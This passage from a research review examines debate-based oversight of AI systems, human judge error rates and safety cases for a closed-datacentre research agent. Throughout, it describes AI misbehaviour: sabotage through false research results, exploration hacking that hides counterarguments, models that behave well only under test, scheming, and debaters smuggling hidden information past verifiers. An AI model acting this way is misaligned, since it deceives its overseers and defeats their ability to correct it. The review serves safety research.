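Wei Dai also asked which questions have an argument that holds up despite an ε-fraction of errors. In his analogy, an oracle determines whether any given computer program will eventually halt, μ gives all programs equal weight, and the debate is about one program T. If Alice can't settle the question without the oracle, she needs its answers about T and related programs. Those programs are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject every answer she needs. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the question. Bob does so in the version with Cliff, because the system saves the copy after the debate has started.

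The same problem arises with ordinary questions. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can rewrite 1,000 answers. If a debate about caffeine depends on 300 of those questions, he can rewrite all 300 answers, so Alice has no chance, however redundant her argument is.

Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε, so this objection remains unanswered. One response would be to define μ separately for each topic, so that Bob could reject only 1% of the questions about caffeine. But people would then have to be right on 99% of the questions on every topic, which is a much stronger assumption than being right on 99% overall. That assumption fails wherever most people share a false belief that affects many questions on one topic.

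Another response is to have Bob choose the classifier before he sees the question. He could still cover all of H's errors, since they don't depend on the debate, but he couldn't aim his whole allowance at one topic. Cliff would then have to plan for every possible debate instead of one. Bob might also win more debates by using his allowance to block true claims than by correcting H, and some false claims would then get through.

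### Work on robust computations

No published work appears to have proved a theorem about the rejection rule, extended it or tested it. Irving hoped to combine it with forthcoming work on recursive debate with computationally limited debaters. The first version of prover-estimator debate, which fits this description, came out a month later without the rule.

Other papers from 2026 study a related property. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a share ε of the answers it receives from the oracle change. If a computation receives 300 answers, 1% is three, however many other questions exist, so Wei Dai's objection about the allowance doesn't apply.

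If people are wrong on at most a set share of a computation's questions, the result is the same as with perfect answers. This protects against systematic errors as well as random ones, but the limit has to hold for each computation separately. The whole procedure also has to be written out in advance. This prevents the AI from steering people to other questions as a debater can, but it may be impossible for an open-ended task.

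In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work of checking such computations by saving and restoring the AI's state, as Irving does with Cliff. The verifier asks the AI about its work, resets it and asks again, so the AI can't adjust one answer to fit another. This fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the reset doesn't reach, and the same would apply to Cliff.

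An experiment tested the method on procedures that queried a simple image classifier up to 67 million times about whether partial views of a handwritten digit showed a particular number, then took the majority answer. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of those answers, although at the largest sizes the AI's side of the proof took about 60 times as long as running the procedure. The experiment counted the classifier's answers as correct by definition, so the method can catch an AI that misreports what the classifier would output, but not a classifier that is wrong about the digit.

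### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate protocol that requires redundancy in arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person answers the last question.

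Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers do, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so she loses. If she says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it do not. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. The argument's sensitivity to errors is 4 here, and is equivalent to the stability factor s in prover-estimator debate. In a debate with d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/sᵈ, and repeating the debate enough times makes it almost certain that he catches it at least once.

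Li and colleagues treat human answers as correct, but a rough calculation suggests how much error their protocol could tolerate. With s = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice loses at least one debate in 64, or 1.6%. If people are wrong on 1% of the final questions that Bob reaches, her loss rate could fall to 0.6%, while an honest Alice could lose up to 1% of the time. Supervisors could then no longer tell the two apart by counting defeats. They can be sure of separating them only if the error rate stays below about 0.8%, or below 0.05% with five levels. Requiring each step to be redundant helps, but the tolerance shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper.

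Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can work with substantially fewer human answers. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing that assumption.

Debaters can also exploit this tolerance. In doubly-efficient debate, the verifier accepts Alice's stated probabilities if they are close enough to the raters' answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can shift its probabilities within that margin to convey information about a hidden hypothesis and still win. Each shift reveals little, but the total information revealed can grow with the number of rounds. They propose checking for deviations that persist across several rounds, which gives the verifier more work.

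### More than one number for human error

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, argued that theorists need a much richer account of human error than a single ε. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or judging questions too hard for them, and many of those mistakes are close to random. Errors caused by manipulation are directed and predictable. *Can we trust the judge* proposes to describe human judgment with signal detection theory and to include known cognitive biases in the adversarial training of debate models. Either approach might identify where some errors occur, so that ε would have to cover only the rest.

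*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces the single ε with two rates for each round of a conversation between a person and a language model. One is how often a check passes a false claim, and the other is how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Because the person is the verifier, human answers no longer define what is correct. Each application must supply its own values for both rates. If the model can influence which checks the person performs, researchers would need to measure the rates on those checks rather than on a sample of ordinary ones.

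## How safety cases handle the judge's errors

A developer who deploys a system trained by debate has to quantify assumptions like these and show that they hold, usually in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

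In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what a safety case for debate would have to contain. They call it a sketch because parts of it depend on research that nobody has done yet, and they don't think current techniques could make the argument strong.

### An AI researcher in a closed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside the company that built it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question and let it run for about 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the datacentre so that nothing carries over to the next question. A second copy of the model discusses research ideas with staff but can't run code, and it would need a similar safety case of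 its own.

The questions are about AI research, such as how to make a model unlearn something, and don't involve value judgments. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, in which the agent returns false results that its developers then rely on.

The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Four claims support it:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
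2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Here ε is the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, whereas in the ε-fraction assumption it was the share of questions that people get wrong.

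The first claim fails if a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. One of their proposed tests keeps training Bob against a fixed Alice. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. They regard the lack of a reliable test as a major gap.

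To support the third claim, the developer continues debate training during deployment. The system debates every answer and action, and the developer retrains it at regular intervals. The fourth claim needs a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let r be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, and T the number of decisions. (The paper writes ρ for r.) Buhl and colleagues suggest that a full version of the case could limit the total loss to the order of

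rk√T + rε′T.

The first term comes from the delay in retraining, and the second from errors that continued training doesn't remove, including the judges' systematic errors. When the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

### What the case assumes about judges

The second claim requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M, the procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument, and that M's answers be mostly true. For M to be right, its way of breaking down arguments must be suited to finding the truth, the people who answer its questions must be good enough judges, and small changes in their answers must not alter its conclusions.

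On the judges, Buhl and colleagues write that "random errors should wash out over the course of training", and ask only about systematic error, such as arguments that exploit biases or emotions. They need two limits, one on how far human judgment departs from reality and one on how far the learned judge departs from human judgment. They suggest evidence for both and name its weaknesses:

| What the case must show | Evidence | Weakness they concede |
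|---|---|---|
| People's systematic error is limited where the right answers are known | Compare verdicts in trial debates with the right answers | The result may not carry over to other subjects |
| It is limited where nobody knows the right answers | Check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them | People may have biases that nobody knows about |
| The learned judge's systematic error is limited | Tests showing that the judge can't scheme or deceive | The argument may fail for a very capable judge |

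The third row covers only part of the problem, because a test of the judge's ability to deceive wouldn't detect the errors the judge makes by imitating people imperfectly.

Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. In the earlier worst case, it might be very little. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer each debate to any of 300 end questions, and the agent may be wrong in at most 0.1% of cases. People could then be consistently wrong on no more than about one end question in 300,000. To confirm such a rate directly, researchers would need about 900,000 answers without an error.

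A less powerful dishonest debater or a better protocol would make the requirement easier to meet. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong, giving judges better tools, and finding the right number and type of judges. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

### If only the judges fail

Suppose the company asks its agent whether a new training method stops models from deceiving users. The true answer is no, because a model trained this way has learned to recognise tests and behaves well only in them. But nearly all judges believe that a model is honest if it passes enough honesty tests, and the learned judge has copied this belief. Every other part of the case works as intended:

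- The debaters explore fully and reach equilibrium. They have found that "the model passed forty tests" wins.
- Debate gives the same answer as M, which is also wrong, because M puts the same final question to the same people.
- The conclusion is stable. The judges are so sure of their answer that small changes make no difference.
- Training during deployment keeps the agent's behaviour as it was, and continues to reward the wrong answer.
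- The datacentre lets nothing out except the paper.

The second claim is now false. The fourth is still true as a conditional, but it concerns an agent with a lower error rate than this one. The top claim might still be true by luck, if the mistake does no harm, but the case no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it.

Full exploration makes this failure more likely, because a debater has to try the argument about the forty tests before it can learn that the argument wins. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is wrong.

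The final check on the paper has the same weakness. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the staff accept it only if it wins every debate. If judges pass a false paper 10% of the time, independently and at random, it will survive five debates once in 100,000 attempts. But it will survive all five every time if the judges pass it because of a belief they all share.

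Systematic errors also affect the calculation behind the fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error and argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can commit in one run. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, sabotage takes 20 bad ones, and 0.1% of actions are bad. A run then contains two bad actions on average, and if they occur independently, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a trillion.

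Now suppose the same 0.1% average comes from a single false belief that matters in only one run out of 50. In those runs, 5% of actions are bad, or about 100 per run, which is enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues propose using a probability distribution for the error rate, which could represent this clustering of errors if it described how the rate varies between runs.

They also find it plausible that people make fewer mistakes on the questions where mistakes would do the most damage. That would help, but a model with harmful goals would look for the exceptions.

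### The evidence the case needs and the experiments so far

Researchers have run trial debates of the kind the sketch asks for, with human judges and questions whose answers were known. They have also looked for known biases, with mostly unfavorable results, since rhetorical devices and false prior beliefs both shifted verdicts in a consistent direction.

The debates were about fiction, detective stories, COVID-19 and popular science, while the agent would work on AI research. A programmer judging a disputed experiment may have fewer false beliefs about it than a layperson has about supersonic aircraft, or just different ones. Nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, so error rates could be higher in practice. The largest of these studies included 448 debates, enough to detect a bias of several percentage points but far too few to establish an error rate of 0.1%.

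For questions closer to the agent's work, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes two sources of known answers. One is tasks that an expert can judge reliably and a non-expert can't, with the non-expert standing in for the overmatched supervisor. The other is research that people finished too recently for the model to have learned the results. Debates about such research would test judges on the right subject, although finished projects may differ from open ones in how clear their answers are.

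### The UK institute's research on judges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Buhl and her co-authors work, lists improving human judgment as a research priority. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing a process that gets good results from flawed participants. AISI assumes that the model knows more than its raters, who may have help from weaker AI systems.

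Several of its questions concern how raters use information and help. People can sometimes tell from an expert's tone or crispness whether to trust them, even without understanding the subject, and AISI asks whether AI models give similar signals, perhaps in their internal workings. Debate training would soon teach every debater to use whatever tone judges trust, so internal signals look more promising, as long as they don't affect the reward. AISI also asks which questions people should put to a stronger model, and whether raters ignore AI assistants or follow them uncritically.

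The agenda also includes running oversight protocols with human participants. The proposals include reproducing the benefit of cross-examination, testing prover-estimator debate with people as the debaters, and measuring how much small changes in the inputs affect the outcome. The last would provide evidence for the stability claim, for which the safety case sketch has none.

AISI is also interested in people who audit the actions of AI agents. These auditors may read unfamiliar code, and nearly everything they see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Lapses of attention are partly random, so a second auditor may catch what the first missed. But if the same uneventful work makes all auditors less careful, they will mostly err in one direction, by letting bad actions through.

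Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make the broader argument for this programme in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to overseeing finished systems, yet researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgments. They identify five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by expertise.

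The debate sketch avoids the second bottleneck by excluding questions about values. A learned judge would ease the third, and debate is meant to ease the fifth. The first and fourth could remain even if debate works as designed. To reject the argument about the forty tests, for example, a judge has to reason counterfactually about whether a deceptive model would also have passed them.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points to psychological research that could help. Psychologists have long documented that irrelevant alternatives change people's preferences, that anchors distort their estimates and that people stop searching once an answer seems good enough. But researchers have rarely applied this work to judgments of open-ended text, which is what debate judges read.

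### Research that people are bad at checking

The safety case sketch relies on people having relatively few systematic biases about AI research, although its authors expected some cognitive biases and reasoning failures to remain. A year later, three of the four (Buhl, Pfau and Irving) joined Aleksandr Bowkis in writing *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which gives a less hopeful view of research into whether AI systems are safe.

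That research involves many *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Nineteenth-century physicists made a similar mistake when they widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but experiments and new theories eventually corrected them. A mistaken safety assessment, however, might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

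The paper argues that using AI agents for this research would make errors harder to find, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, reviewers would catch 80 of them, and training removes those 80. The agent is now much more accurate, but reviewers catch none of the 20 errors that remain. A clean review could mean that the work has no mistakes or that it has only mistakes the reviewers can't see.

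Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that people make, and produce more work than anyone can review carefully. Some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

Errors can also arise when researchers combine sound results. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a new model is not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. All ten assume the same theory of how such models behave, so they are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 50% at first, and each study's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the studies were independent, together they would lower the chance to 0.1%.

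But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the studies will look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times higher. A thousand more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

A company could base its assessment on a few key studies, which would be connected in simpler ways. It would then have to trust whoever chose them, and that might be an AI agent. Debate could break the assessment into smaller questions, but some of those would still be fuzzy, such as how relevant one experiment is. According to the paper, this is useful as long as people judge the smaller questions better than the whole, but it is an open question whether they do in alignment research.

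The fourth claim of the debate safety case is that the deployment context can tolerate some errors. Errors that do little harm inside the datacentre may still do serious harm once people use the results, which weakens this claim. For example, one paper that wrongly concludes that the next model is safe could do great harm if the company acts on it, and the error might come from a single misjudgment that the company's staff share.

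### What developers require

Buhl and colleagues noted that by 2025 several AI companies had committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. In September 2026, after several incidents with misaligned agents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

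Some of OpenAI's guidelines concern errors in the reward. The Indian Express (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*) reports that OpenAI recommends checking training data both automatically and manually, and adjusting graders, the systems that score a model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*) reports that developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model has generated data or graded other models, so that they can undo the effects. This would help repair the damage from a faulty learned judge once someone has discovered the fault.

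Under other guidelines, IT之家 reports, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. This protects well against individual lapses, because a bad run goes ahead only if every reviewer misses the problem, but it does little against a mistaken assumption they all share.

The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists audits, a description of the remaining risks, and pre-mortems, a form of organised dissent. Of these measures, pre-mortems guard best against shared assumptions, because they give someone a reason to question what everyone else accepts. None of the three accounts mentions a requirement to measure systematic errors by human judges or reviewers, though the debate safety case would need that measurement.

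thezvi approves of the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on enumerating risks. Buhl and colleagues face a similar problem with human biases, since they can test only for those that someone has thought of.

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. During training, the company relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can reach), because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. Its approach therefore depends less than the debate safety case on judges rewarding the right answers, but people still have to decide whether the combined protections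 are enough.

### Combining debate with other evidence

Buhl and colleagues don't expect debate alone to be enough for a safety case. They suggest adding tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, and argue that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws.

How much this helps depends on whether the arguments fail together. If each of two arguments has a probability p of being wrong, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

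P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 3.7% of the time. If the arguments always fail together, the second doesn't reduce the 10% risk.

Behavioural tests don't require a judge to follow a debate, so they can expose a dishonest agent that has learned to win debates. But people choose the tests and interpret the results. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. This worked because staff had noticed them. In the example with the forty honesty tests, better scores would have strengthened the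 false belief.

Researchers studying a model's internal workings might find that it can detect when it is being tested, even if its answers don't show this. To interpret such a signal, they need examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, which people usually have to label. The labellers' mistakes could resemble those of debate judges. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to deceive in a known way, but then they have to judge how closely that model resembles the system they are worried about.

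Containment depends least on the judge, because a datacentre without an outside connection limits what an agent can do regardless of which arguments people find persuasive. Containment's weaknesses are mostly technical, and OpenAI concluded from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Containment also can't stop an agent from delivering a paper with false claims, since the paper is what the company wants from the agent.

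Staff can check some of a paper's claims by repeating the work. If the agent has invented data or hidden a bug, they can rerun the experiment and compare the results without deciding which debater sounds right. Rerunning the forty tests would not have exposed the mistake about them, because the model would pass them again.

A developer could look for overlaps of this kind by listing the human judgments that each piece of evidence depends on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* refers to a similar method from safety engineering, which uses Bayesian belief networks to map how uncertainties are connected. Such a map would probably show that two studies used the same technique, but it would be less likely to include the belief that passing enough tests proves honesty, because in the example hardly anyone at the company doubts it.
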